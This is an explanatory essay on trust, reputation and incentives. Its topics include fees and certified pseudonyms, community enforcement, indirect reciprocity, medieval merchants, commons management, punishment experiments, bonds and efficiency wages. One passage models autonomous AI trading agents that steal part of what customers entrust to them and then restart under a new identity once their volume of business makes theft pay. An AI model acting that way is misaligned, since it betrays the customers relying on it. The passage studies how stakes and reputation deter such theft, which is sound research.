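A marketplace could instead charge an entry fee for each name. In the entrusting game, a fee of just over 11 would cost a returning cheat more than 10 in today's terms. An honest newcomer would lose about as much as under the mildest effective distrust, but the fee goes to someone else and the principal can trust the newcomer straight away. Unlike a bond, a fee doesn't require anyone to decide whether a betrayal took place. But people value money differently. If a rich player cares about a given sum only a hundredth as much as a poor one,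 deterring the rich player takes a fee a hundred times as high, which will keep the poor player out. Any compromise may exclude some honest people and still fail to deter the richest cheats.

Friedman and Resnick preferred to let people commit to a single name. A trusted intermediary would give each person one certified pseudonym, or "once-in-a-lifetime identifier", for each community. People could still use other names, but others would distrust them, so anyone who planned to behave well would choose the certified one. Newcomers would no longer have to pay dues, because a cheat could not come back posing as a newcomer.

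The intermediary doesn't need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. She can then show the sheet to the community as proof that her pseudonym is genuine. A blind signature does the same thing electronically. She should wait before using the name, though, or the intermediary might guess from the timing that it is hers. The scheme also requires a reliable way of checking real identities, so that the intermediary can recognise a person who applies twice.

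### When a good record is worth cashing in

In the calculations so far, a cheat gains 10 regardless of its record. In practice, an agent with a better record gets bigger jobs, which gives it more to steal. Gatta and colleagues model this problem for AI agents, meaning programs that find paid work and handle money with little supervision. Some of these agents trade over public blockchains, where a new identity can cost very little and need not be traceable to any person or firm.

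In the model, an agent's record consists of its average rating and the amount of evidence behind that rating. Together, these determine how much business customers entrust to it. In each round, the agent can work honestly for a fee and choose how much effort to put into quality, or it can steal part of what customers entrusted to it and restart with almost no record. The following example uses values from the researchers' simulations and sets the largest possible volume of business at 100.

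| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Fee for honest work | 6% of volume |
| Share of volume the agent can steal | 70% |
| Cost of restarting | 5 |
| Volume entrusted to a restarted agent | 1 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 |

In the limiting case where ratings change so slowly that volume stays constant, an honest agent earns 6 per cent of its volume every round forever, which is worth 60 per cent of that volume today. Stealing yields 70 per cent at once, less the cost of restarting, plus the small value of operating under a new name. Honesty is worth 12 and theft about 9.5 to an agent with a volume of 20, but at a volume of 80 honesty is worth 48 and theft about 51.5. The agent becomes dishonest once its volume passes about 45, so customers are safest with agents of modest standing.

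Reputation alone is enough if the agent is more patient. With a discount factor of 0.95, the stream of fees from honest dealing is worth 120 per cent of volume, well above the 70 per cent the agent can steal, and a better record makes the agent more reliable. In general, temptation grows with the record if the share the agent can steal exceeds f/(1 − δ), where f is the fee rate and δ the discount factor. Higher fees therefore make agents more honest, much as the price premium keeps a honey seller from diluting the honey.

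An agent caught cheating might also keep its old name and, despite a lower rating, still attract some customers because of its long history. Gatta and colleagues found that agents generally had reason to cheat in fewer situations if a betrayal wiped out the whole record. A marketplace should therefore make sure that a long history doesn't protect an agent from the consequences of a serious betrayal.

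Where reputation isn't enough, the marketplace can require the agent to post a stake, a sum proportional to its volume that it forfeits if it cheats. Suppose the stake is 10 per cent of volume and locking it up costs the agent 3 per cent of the stake per round in lost earnings. Theft now yields only 60 per cent of volume, while honest work is worth 57 per cent. The difference, 3 per cent of volume, is less than the cost of restarting even at a volume of 100, so the agent stays honest at every volume.

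This protection reduces honest agents' income by a twentieth. The cost depends on what they could otherwise do with the money they stake. If locking up the stake costs more per round than a fraction 1 − δ of its value, an agent that stays honest forever gives up more than the stake is worth. A larger stake can then make cheating more tempting for agents with a lot of business, although in the limiting case it never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as fees exceed the cost of the stake. Paying interest on the stake would reduce the problem.

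The model has not yet been tested against data from real markets for AI agents, and it treats agents as calculating profit-seekers. In the model, stakes can also leave customers with worse work. An agent invests in quality to earn better ratings and win more business, but a stake makes each extra piece of business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to invest. Gatta and colleagues prove that among agents that always stay honest, a larger stake never improves the quality of work and may reduce it. They recommend setting the stake no higher than needed to prevent betrayal.

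## How do communities uphold norms without a central enforcer?

Villages, trades and informal networks often have no central body to keep records and exclude cheats, as the company behind an online marketplace does. Yet their members keep promises to people they may not meet again for years. They rely partly on social norms, which *The Evolution of Norms* defines as rules of behaviour that people help to enforce even when a breach has not hurt them.

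Third parties matter because repetition does little for people who keep changing partners. Suppose that after a betrayal in the entrusting game only the victim withdraws her trust, and that the agent meets her again with probability r in each later round. The effect on the agent is the same as if a lasting partner noticed betrayals only with probability r, so it does best to honour trust if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + r).

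With nine possible partners, the discount factor has to be at least 0.9, and with ninety-nine it has to be at least 0.99. If every principal hears of a betrayal and refuses to trust the agent, the threshold falls to 1/2, the same as with a single principal.

Kandori (1992) proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community revises the labels systematically.

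### When nobody keeps a record

Kandori found that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation when its members know only their own experience and can't recognise one another. Everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma with random partners and cooperates until somebody defects against them. From then on they defect against everyone, so one defection spreads from person to person until it comes back to whoever started it.

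With the payoffs of the entrusting game and a community of four, this threat keeps people honest if their discount factor is at least about 0.69. If victims could recognise the cheat but told nobody, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.75.

The threat is credible only if victims pass the defection on. In the prisoner's dilemma they have a reason to, because defecting earns them 10 more in the current round whatever their partner does. In a large group, though, a victim may prefer to accept the loss and prolong the community's cooperation. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, explain that contagion then needs either a large gain from defecting or some way of stopping the spread.

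A cheated principal in the entrusting game has even less reason to punish the next agent by refusing to trust him. If there are ten agents and one has just betrayed her, she can expect the next to be honest nine times in ten. Trusting him is worth 18 to her on average and refusing is worth 10, so she trusts him. Agents can work this out, so the threat of contagion no longer deters them from cheating. Xie and Lee (2012), in *Social Norms and Trust among Strangers*, proved that contagion works only if principals do almost as well without trust as with it. In the entrusting game, their condition is met only if there are no more than two agents.

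Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, found a way round this for a related game, in which a seller chooses how much effort to make even when the buyer distrusts him. Buyers who are cheated early in the game behave as normal until an agreed date. By then, a dishonest seller has probably cheated most of the other buyers too, so each victim expects trust to collapse anyway and is willing to withdraw her own. The method needs patient players and a lot of coordination among people who never speak.

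Contagion also leads people to punish the innocent, and a single mistake can start it. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that cooperation can survive a small rate of mistakes if everyone sees a random public signal and uses it to end the punishment together and start again. But Ellison conceded that one person who always defected would still make cooperation collapse.

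In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that cooperation is impossible in a large anonymous group with an unpredictable number of constant defectors, however patient everyone else is. To deter other members from always defecting too, one more defector would have to noticeably reduce how much others cooperate, but in a large group the effect is almost zero. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being a constant defector, people do best in groups on the order of a hundred, even though smaller groups give them fewer opportunities to trade.

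Recognising one another helps less than one might expect, because people are slow to learn who defected when they can only infer it from how others act. Talking helps a great deal. If partners compare blacklists before each deal, the patience they need, measured by 1/(1 − δ), has to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the group's size, whereas without talk it has to grow at least as fast as the square root. For 10,000 people, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100.

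Contagion has sustained little cooperation in the laboratory. Duffy and Ochs used the same payoffs as the entrusting game, in cents, and a 90 per cent chance of another round. In theory, contagion could have sustained full cooperation among their groups of 14. People who kept the same partner throughout a game cooperated more as they gained experience. People who changed partners every round began at about the same level, but their cooperation soon fell towards zero. Yet in the sessions where the researchers asked, between half and four-fifths of subjects were willing to cooperate if enough others did.

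Showing subjects their partner's last move made little difference. One likely reason is that a defection in the prisoner's dilemma could be either cheating or punishment for cheating.

Records worked better in a trust game, where only agents can betray. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011) found in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers* that without records, principals trusted agents only about a third of the time, and agents honoured that trust at about the same rate. Both rates rose significantly when principals could see an agent's whole history in the current game. Seeing only the agent's last choice helped less reliably. When principals had to pay a small fee to see the history, only a quarter bought it, and agents couldn't tell who had. Both rates were still higher than with no records.

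### What should count as bad conduct?

A shared record needs a rule for judging what people do. Biologists and economists study such rules as part of indirect reciprocity, which means treating people according to how they have treated others. In the standard model, the donation game, one person can give up, say, 1 point so that another gains 5. The two never swap roles, so any reward for helping has to come from somebody else.

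Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, proposed the simplest rule. Helping raises a person's score, refusing lowers it, and people help those with good scores. A problem arises when Anna meets Ben, who never helps anyone. Refusing him saves her 1 unit, but observers see only the refusal and she may later lose help worth 5 units, so she does better to help him. Everyone else reasons the same way, so Ben keeps receiving help even though he never gives any.

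A workable rule must therefore distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, so observers must consider who was refused. Murase and Hilbe (2024) compare four rules in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*.

| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
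| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Shunning removes Anna's reason to help Ben, who has a bad name, but it also gives her a bad name whatever she does. Bad names then spread to people who happen to meet someone with a bad name. Under simple standing and stern judging, Anna can refuse to help Ben and keep her good name. Both rules can sustain cooperation if everyone agrees about everyone's reputation.

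Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, searched systematically for rules that could maintain cooperation. They allowed a judgement to depend on the act and on the reputations of both people, which gives 4,096 combinations of a way of judging and a way of acting. Eight succeeded, and they are known as the "leading eight". Under all eight, helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing to help one earns a bad reputation. A good person can refuse to help a bad one and keep their good reputation, and a bad person can regain a good reputation by helping a good one. The eight differ on other conduct towards people with bad reputations. For example, anyone who helps such a person gets a bad reputation under stern judging, but not under simple standing.

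### When people disagree about who is good

In practice, people see different events and sometimes misread them. Suppose Anna mistakes Ben's help for a refusal and later refuses to help him. Neighbours who saw Ben help think she has refused a good man, so they mark her as bad. If Charlie, who missed all this, then helps Anna, stern judges among the neighbours mark him as bad too.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated the "leading eight" rules for judging reputations, with private opinions and a 5 per cent chance of misreading each act. In these conditions stern judging, one of the best rules when reputations are public, assigned reputations at random. When people could copy the most successful strategy, and help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, four of the eight rules were in use less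 than 1 per cent of the time. Consistent standing, the most robust rule, was in use 89 per cent of the time. But across a range of conditions, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent even where that rule was common.

Murase and Hilbe traced these failures to how closely people's opinions agree. If opinions are statistically independent, Anna can't infer from her own view of Ben what an observer thinks of him. She can't know which refusals will look justified, so she does best by helping everyone or nobody. They proved that when opinions are independent, no cooperative rule of this kind is stable against people who act differently.

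Some rules work better when everyone sees the same events, but others do not. If everyone watches every act and only occasionally misjudges it, simple standing is stable as long as help is worth more than what the helper gives up, but less than about twice as much. Above that limit, a good name is so valuable that it is safer to help even people one thinks badly of, in case an observer thinks well of them, and bad conduct then goes unpunished.

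Gossip makes people agree more about each other's reputations. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe re-analysed, people copy each other's opinions between rounds. Under stern judging with a 2 per cent error rate and no gossip, people think well of only half the others, so they help half the time. If gossip removes half the disagreement that independent judges would have, the rate of helping rises to 87.5 per cent. Replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores may also help, because one misread act need not then change a person's standing (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023, *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*).

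The model depends on people agreeing, though, and they can agree on something false. Even without malice, errors are common enough to limit what a community can ask of its members. Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*, found that community enforcement under noise best suits low-stakes relationships, such as exchanging advice or job recommendations. This is a serious limit for someone who wants to entrust her savings to another person.

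Researchers have recently tried gossip on language-model agents, which are programs that choose their actions by generating text. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told such agents to pursue their own interests in a donation game where no pair met twice. Without gossip, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat never helped, while GPT-4o Mini helped 36 per cent of the time. When recipients could post public comments about donors, cooperation rose, and the agents gradually isolated persistent defectors. Models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly helped only when a good name would pay, whereas some chat models helped even when it would not. Agents that ignored the gossip and never helped would also have been in equilibrium, so the theory alone could not have predicted the result. (In Wu and Silva's *Gossip Agents* (2026), where wider gossip also affected cooperation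 among learning programs, the design made each program's reward depend directly on its reputation, so it assumes the concern for a good name that Zhu and colleagues were testing for.)

### Merchants and diamond dealers

The most famous historical case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and whose letters survived in a storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. A merchant would ship goods to an agent in another port, who sold them and could easily lie about the price. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Avner Greif, 1989) argues that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, shared news of cheating, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member until he had paid compensation. In Greif's best-known example, from around 1055, a Jerusalem agent accused of embezzlement complained that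 merchants as far away as Sicily had broken off relations with him.

*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) argues that a merchant in Sicily had a self-interested reason to turn away a useful agent who had cheated someone else, because a known cheat is more expensive to keep honest. To illustrate this with the payoffs of the entrusting game, suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.8, can take 30 by betraying the merchant, and earns 10 a round when out of work. The merchant decides how much of the 40 from honoured trust to pay him.

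If each job has a one-in-four chance of ending after any round for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct, an agent with a clean record stays honest for a wage of 14, because he will always find another employer. A known cheat needs 18, because nobody else will hire him and he therefore has less to lose by cheating again. The merchant prefers the agent with the clean record, since she keeps 26 with him and only 22 with the cheat. Merchants therefore have their own reason to boycott cheats, but only while they expect each other to do the same.

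Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, disputed that any such coalition existed. They argued that none of Greif's examples shows one at work, and that the Maghribis took disputes to court and also did business with outsiders. Greif replied the same year, in *The Maghribi traders: a reappraisal?*, that many of the Maghribis' legal cases had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that courts played a marginal part in keeping overseas agents honest.

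The letters may not be enough to settle whether the coalition enforced honesty. An effective threat of boycott produces few boycotts, so one would expect few cases whether the coalition worked well or never existed. Greif's model shows that a coalition could have enforced honesty, but it is weaker evidence that this one did. The traders could also have used courts and reputation together.

Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how New York diamond dealers handed over valuable stones on a spoken agreement. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, who knew the trade. If a member did not pay what the arbitrators had awarded, the club publicly posted his name and informed diamond exchanges abroad. A dealer who lost a case but paid could usually keep it quiet, which gave him a good reason to pay. Many dealers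 also belonged to the same close religious communities, so a dishonest dealer could lose his standing there as well as in the trade.

The diamond trade operated without the state for most purposes, but its club still had authority over members. It could fine and suspend them, which is control. Its arbitrators also decided what had happened and announced one verdict to everybody, which gossip does badly. This provided the agreement that Murase and Hilbe's model requires.

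### Pastures and canals

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a resource such as a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal. Each user gains by taking a little more, but if all do so, they ruin the resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had managed shared resources themselves, some for centuries, and compared them with others that had failed. Many economists had assumed that only private ownership or state control could prevent overuse.

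She drew eight design principles from the lasting cases. The resource has clear boundaries and a clearly defined group of users. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect can help to change them. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. People can settle disputes cheaply, and outside authorities respect their right to organise. Where the resource is part of a larger system, the community forms one layer of a larger organisation. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, later examined 91 studies and found the principles well supported, though they refined some of them.

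The communities that lasted monitored their members and punished those who broke the rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money. This is control by the definition used earlier, although the herders ran it themselves. Ostrom's work is evidence that a community can do without an outside enforcer, but it gives little support to the idea that shared values alone will protect a valuable resource.

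Her cases also show how a community can make monitoring easy. Where farmers take turns using a canal, the next in line has a strong reason to arrive on time and notice if his neighbour runs over, because he gets the water next. Since he is already there, catching a cheat takes almost no effort. A small first fine also makes sense where people sometimes break rules by mistake. An honest farmer who misjudged the time learns that others are watching, but isn't driven out.

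### Who bears the cost of punishment?

Punishing a cheat usually requires some sacrifice from the punisher, while everyone benefits from the cheat's better behaviour, so each member would like somebody else to do it. Expulsion can also hurt the remaining members, because a smaller group may be worth less to them. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that the threat of expulsion can still be effective in such a group, even when everyone knows which round of the game is the last.

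In experiments, people punish others even when they cannot gain by it. For *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put students in groups of four and gave each 20 units of money. Every unit that a student put into a common project paid 0.4 to each of the four, so it cost the giver 0.6 and brought the others 1.2 between them. The groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice. When students could pay 1 unit to reduce another's earnings by 3, many punished those who gave little, and contributions rose from round to round. Contributions fell when students did not have this option.

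People sometimes punish out of anger, but bystanders have less reason to be angry than victims do. In *Norm Enforcement*, Carpenter and Matthews found that some bystanders punished out of indignation and others out of loyalty to a group, though fewer acted out of indignation than earlier studies had suggested.

Punishment can raise contributions without making a group richer, because each act of punishment takes money from both the punisher and the punished. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) found that groups with punishment earned more than groups without it over fifty rounds, but not over ten. In the longer games, the threat of punishment was eventually enough, usually, to keep contributions high. People who are punished may also retaliate. When Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) allowed this in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, people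 became less willing to punish free riders, and contributions were lower.

Some people even punish those who contribute as much as they do, or more. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) measured this in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, running much the same game with students in 16 cities, in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. People rarely punished generous members in Boston and Copenhagen but often did in Athens and Muscat, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines or because they resented being shown up. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more common where people took a laxer view of tax evasion and fare dodging and where the rule of law was weaker. Students from single cities are a poor guide to whole nations, but the results show that the same power to punish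 can lead to very different levels of cooperation.

Laboratory experiments may also overestimate how often people accept a personal loss to punish others. Francesco Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, reviewed the anthropological evidence and found little sign that people in small societies commonly punish alone at a significant loss to themselves. They gossip, ridicule, move away or act together, which spreads the burden or keeps it small. A community that depends on individuals to confront cheats alone is probably relying on rare behaviour.

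### Norms that do harm

These mechanisms can uphold bad norms as well as good ones. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose following a custom lowers each person's payoff by 5 a round and benefits nobody, and neighbours stop dealing with anyone who abandons it. An outcast gains 5 a round but loses the 10 that trust would have brought, so people keep up the custom even if everyone would rather be rid of it. If they also shun anyone who deals with an outcast, as stern judges would, no neighbour will risk making an exception.

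As Duffy and colleagues recount, Pedro Dal Bó showed in 2007 that community enforcement can also sustain unequal, caste-like arrangements among people who are otherwise identical, although two fixed partners could not sustain such an arrangement.

Trust among a group's members often disadvantages outsiders. A group that can punish only its own members has good reason to deal only with them, however honest or skilled a stranger may be. Ogilvie argued in *The European Guilds* (2019) that guilds used their close ties to keep prices high and to shut out women, Jews and migrants. Under Ostrom's first principle, a clear rule about who may use the resource also excludes everyone else.

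A harmful norm can persist because people misjudge what their neighbours think. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed young married men in Riyadh. Most privately approved of women working outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half the true figure, then offered all the men the chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Of those told the figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up, compared with 23 per cent of the others.

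## Which financial stakes can replace supervision, and when do they backfire?

If no community would spread news of a betrayal, a principal can still make betrayal cost the agent money. She can pay the agent more than it could earn elsewhere, hold a bond, exchange hostages with it or give it a share in the result. Any of these may let her supervise the agent less. But financial stakes also affect what the agent attends to and what it infers about the principal, and both effects can make it behave worse.

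### Pay worth keeping

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed paying law enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and checking on their work, so that an officer who took bribes would risk losing a valuable job. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage.

Suppose a bribe is worth 10 and the government catches one corrupt officer in four. An officer who is caught keeps the bribe but loses his job and that year's pay. To deter bribe-taking, the job has to be worth 40 more to an officer than his next best option, because a one-in-four chance of losing 40 offsets a certain gain of 10. If he expects to stay indefinitely and has a discount factor of 0.9, it is enough that the job pays 4 a year more than that option, since 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

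An officer about to retire has only his last year's pay to lose. Becker and Stigler considered a two-period version in which the government can set a different wage for each period. With the figures above, it has to pay an extra 40 in the second period but only 4 in the first, because an officer who is corrupt in the first would also lose the larger payment in the second. Late-career pay, such as a pension that dishonest officers forfeit, therefore protects against corruption in the last period.

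High pay doesn't deter shirking if a dismissed worker can immediately find an equally good job. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, examined what happens when every employer relies on high pay. Firms can't all pay more than one another, but they hire fewer people at higher wages, so a dismissed worker may have to wait for another job. The fear of unemployment then deters shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz concluded that if employers can't monitor workers perfectly, some unemployment must exist in equilibrium.

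In the bribery example, an officer who would never find another job has to earn 4 a year more than he would get while unemployed. If he would have a 50% chance each year of finding an equally good job, he has to earn 22 more. Part of the burden falls on unemployed people who have done nothing wrong. They would gladly work for less, but an employer could not trust them at the lower wage.

The employer has to be reliable too. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) pointed out that the threat of dismissal works only if workers expect the firm to keep those who perform well and dismiss those who don't. A worker who expects to lose the job anyway has no reason to work hard to keep it.

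### Bonds

With a bond, the agent puts up the money. The amount must be at least the temptation divided by the probability of detection, as with a fine. In the entrusting game, that means at least 10 if the principal discovers every betrayal and at least 40 if she discovers one in four.

| Betrayals detected | Bond needed | Extra pay needed each round |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 1 |
| One in four | 40 | 4 |
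| One in ten | 100 | 10 |

(The last column assumes a job with no fixed end, a discount factor of 0.9 and no equally good job to go to.)

In theory, the principal could do without almost all supervision by checking one deal in a thousand and demanding a bond of 10,000. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that James Mirrlees found a similar result in 1974, the "burn them in oil" solution, in which a terrible penalty makes up for a tiny chance of being punished. In practice, few agents could post such a bond. The paper adds that governments have to respect the idea that a punishment should fit the crime. It also cites a conservative 1988 estimate that employee theft cost American businesses 15 to 25 billion dollars a year, so employers had evidently not found a stake that made theft unprofitable.

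Mistaken verdicts limit bonds further. Suppose a judge finds against one betrayer in four but also against one honest agent in twenty. Only the difference between these probabilities, one in five, deters betrayal, so the bond has to rise to 50, and an honest agent loses 2.50 per deal on average. If the judge finds against one honest agent in eight, the bond has to be 80, and an honest agent loses 10 on average, which is everything it gains from being trusted. If the judge wrongly finds against honest agents more often than that, a bond large enough to deter betrayal would also drive them away.

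The principal is a poor choice of judge. After an honest deal she has 20, and a false accusation would bring her another 40 if she could keep the bond. The parties can have a third person hold the bond, but then both have to trust that person. They can also agree that a forfeited bond goes to charity. The principal then gains nothing by lying, but she gets no compensation if the agent betrays her.

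### Hostages

Both sides of a business deal can often cheat, so each may want security from the other. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes how firms support exchange by giving each other "hostages", usually specialised investments that they cannot undo. For instance, a parts maker might build a plant next to a car factory while the car maker pays for tools that fit only that supplier's machines. Both would lose their investment if the relationship broke down.

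In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the entrusting game, each player gets 10 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. If each also gives the other a hostage worth 11 to its owner, and loses it by defecting, cooperation becomes the better choice for both. A player with a cooperative partner then gets 20 by cooperating and 19 by defecting, and a player facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and −1 by defecting.

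The safest hostage is valuable to its owner but worthless to its holder, who then gains nothing by seizing it without cause. The holder could still threaten to destroy it to get better terms, but this is less tempting when the other side holds a hostage too. The parties may not need a court, since each can decide for itself whether the other has cheated, but they still have to notice the cheating and judge it honestly.

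### A share in the result

High pay, bonds and hostages require someone to detect a betrayal and judge it fairly, so they reduce the need for supervision but don't remove it. A share in the result can work even if nobody finds out what the agent did, because harming the principal also harms the agent.

In the entrusting game, the principal receives 20 if the agent honours her trust and nothing if it betrays her. If she promises the agent half of whatever she receives, it earns 30 whether it honours or betrays her trust, and any larger share makes honour more profitable. An equal split leaves her with only 10, no more than if she had trusted no one. But the agent now expects 30 instead of 20, so it could pay her 10 in advance, leaving both with 20. A franchise works in much the same way, in that the owner of a branch pays for the right to run it and then keeps much of the profit.

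Someone still has to measure the result honestly, because an agent that can hide takings can keep more than its share. The agent also bears more risk, since results depend partly on luck. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the cost of this risk to the agent as rα²V/2, where α is the agent's share, V is the variance of the result and r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. If r is 0.1 and V is 100, a half share costs the agent 1.25 and full ownership costs it 5. The principal has to compensate a cautious agent for this risk, so she may prefer to give it a smaller share and accept that it has less reason to be honest.

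A share can also encourage a new kind of misconduct. Becker and Stigler suggested making enforcers partners of crime victims in claiming compensation. An officer would then have a financial reason to pursue offenders instead of taking their bribes, but also a reason to accuse innocent people. (When many agents divide one result, each is also tempted to leave the work to the others.)

### Paying for what can be measured

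Most jobs involve several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Factory workers paid by the piece may work carelessly, or do good work but neglect their machines.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends five hours a week on test practice and five on discussion. The first five hours of each are worth 10 an hour to her pupils, and each further hour is worth 2, so her teaching is worth 100. The school then introduces a bonus for test scores, and she switches to twelve hours of test practice and no discussion. She works two hours more, but her teaching is now worth only 64 (50 + 14). If she finds both tasks equally tiring, even a small bonus is enough to shift all her time to test practice.

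Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be the best contract in such cases, even when one task is easy to measure and the agent responds strongly to money. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it for the agent's attention. This helps explain why owners of franchised shops have strong incentives while managers of identical company-owned shops receive no incentive pay. But a fixed wage produces good work only if people put in some effort without extra pay. The workers in DellaVigna and his colleagues' field experiments did, but not everyone will.

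A principal can also divide the work differently, and in the model the best division gives one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. This is hard to arrange when the same person has to do both kinds of task, such as a surgeon who decides whether an operation is necessary and also performs it. Stakes against theft can create a similar problem, because software agents that have to post them may have less reason to invest in the quality of their work.

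### The day-care fines

The teacher's bonus at least produces more of what the school pays for. A payment or fine can also reduce the conduct it is meant to encourage if it weakens people's other reasons for behaving well, an effect economists call crowding out.

The best-known example comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They added the fines to the monthly bill and dropped them twelve weeks later.

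| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The number of late parents doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

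In *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'* (2005), the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein questioned the data and criticised his colleagues for accepting striking results too easily. In passages quoted by Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to speak to the teachers.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a repeat of the experiment at ten centres, with changes that Rubinstein had suggested. The managers agreed to let Rubinstein phone them, and the researchers recorded each family's lateness separately. Lateness again rose with the fine and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families who had often been late before. The second study makes a record-keeping error a less likely explanation, but the same two economists ran both studies, in the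 same country and with the same small fine.

A fine had the opposite effect in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, as Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction*. After the town began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013, late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. We can't tell which of these differences mattered. The town also had no comparison group, and lateness was already rare there, at about five cases per centre a month compared with eight a week in Haifa.

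### What a payment tells people

*A Fine is a Price* gives one explanation in its title. Before the fine, parents may have thought the teacher who waited was doing them a favour, which they ought not to abuse. Once there was a fine, they could think of the extra time as a service and buy as much as they wanted. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini also had to assume that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price.

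They also offered an explanation in which the parents are entirely selfish. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not be sure how the centre would respond. It might even have excluded a child. Parents inferred from the fine that the worst penalty they faced was 10 shekels, and they still believed this after the centre dropped the fine. The gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks fits this account, because parents would have tested little by little how much lateness the centre would tolerate. If this is right, the fine did not destroy any goodwill, and the study is weak evidence of crowding out.

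Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003) analysed more generally what people can learn from an incentive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) explain in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* that an incentive can reveal what the principal thinks of the agent, what she wants for herself and how unpleasant the task is. For example, if a neighbour offers a surprisingly large sum for walking her dog, people may wonder whether the dog bites.

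A threatened fine can reveal distrust. In a trust game run by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, principals entrusted money to agents, asked for a certain sum back, and could threaten to fine agents who returned less. For any given sum entrusted, agents returned less to principals who threatened a fine, and more to those who could have done so but didn't. Only a third of principals chose not to threaten a fine, but they earned 50 per cent more than the others.

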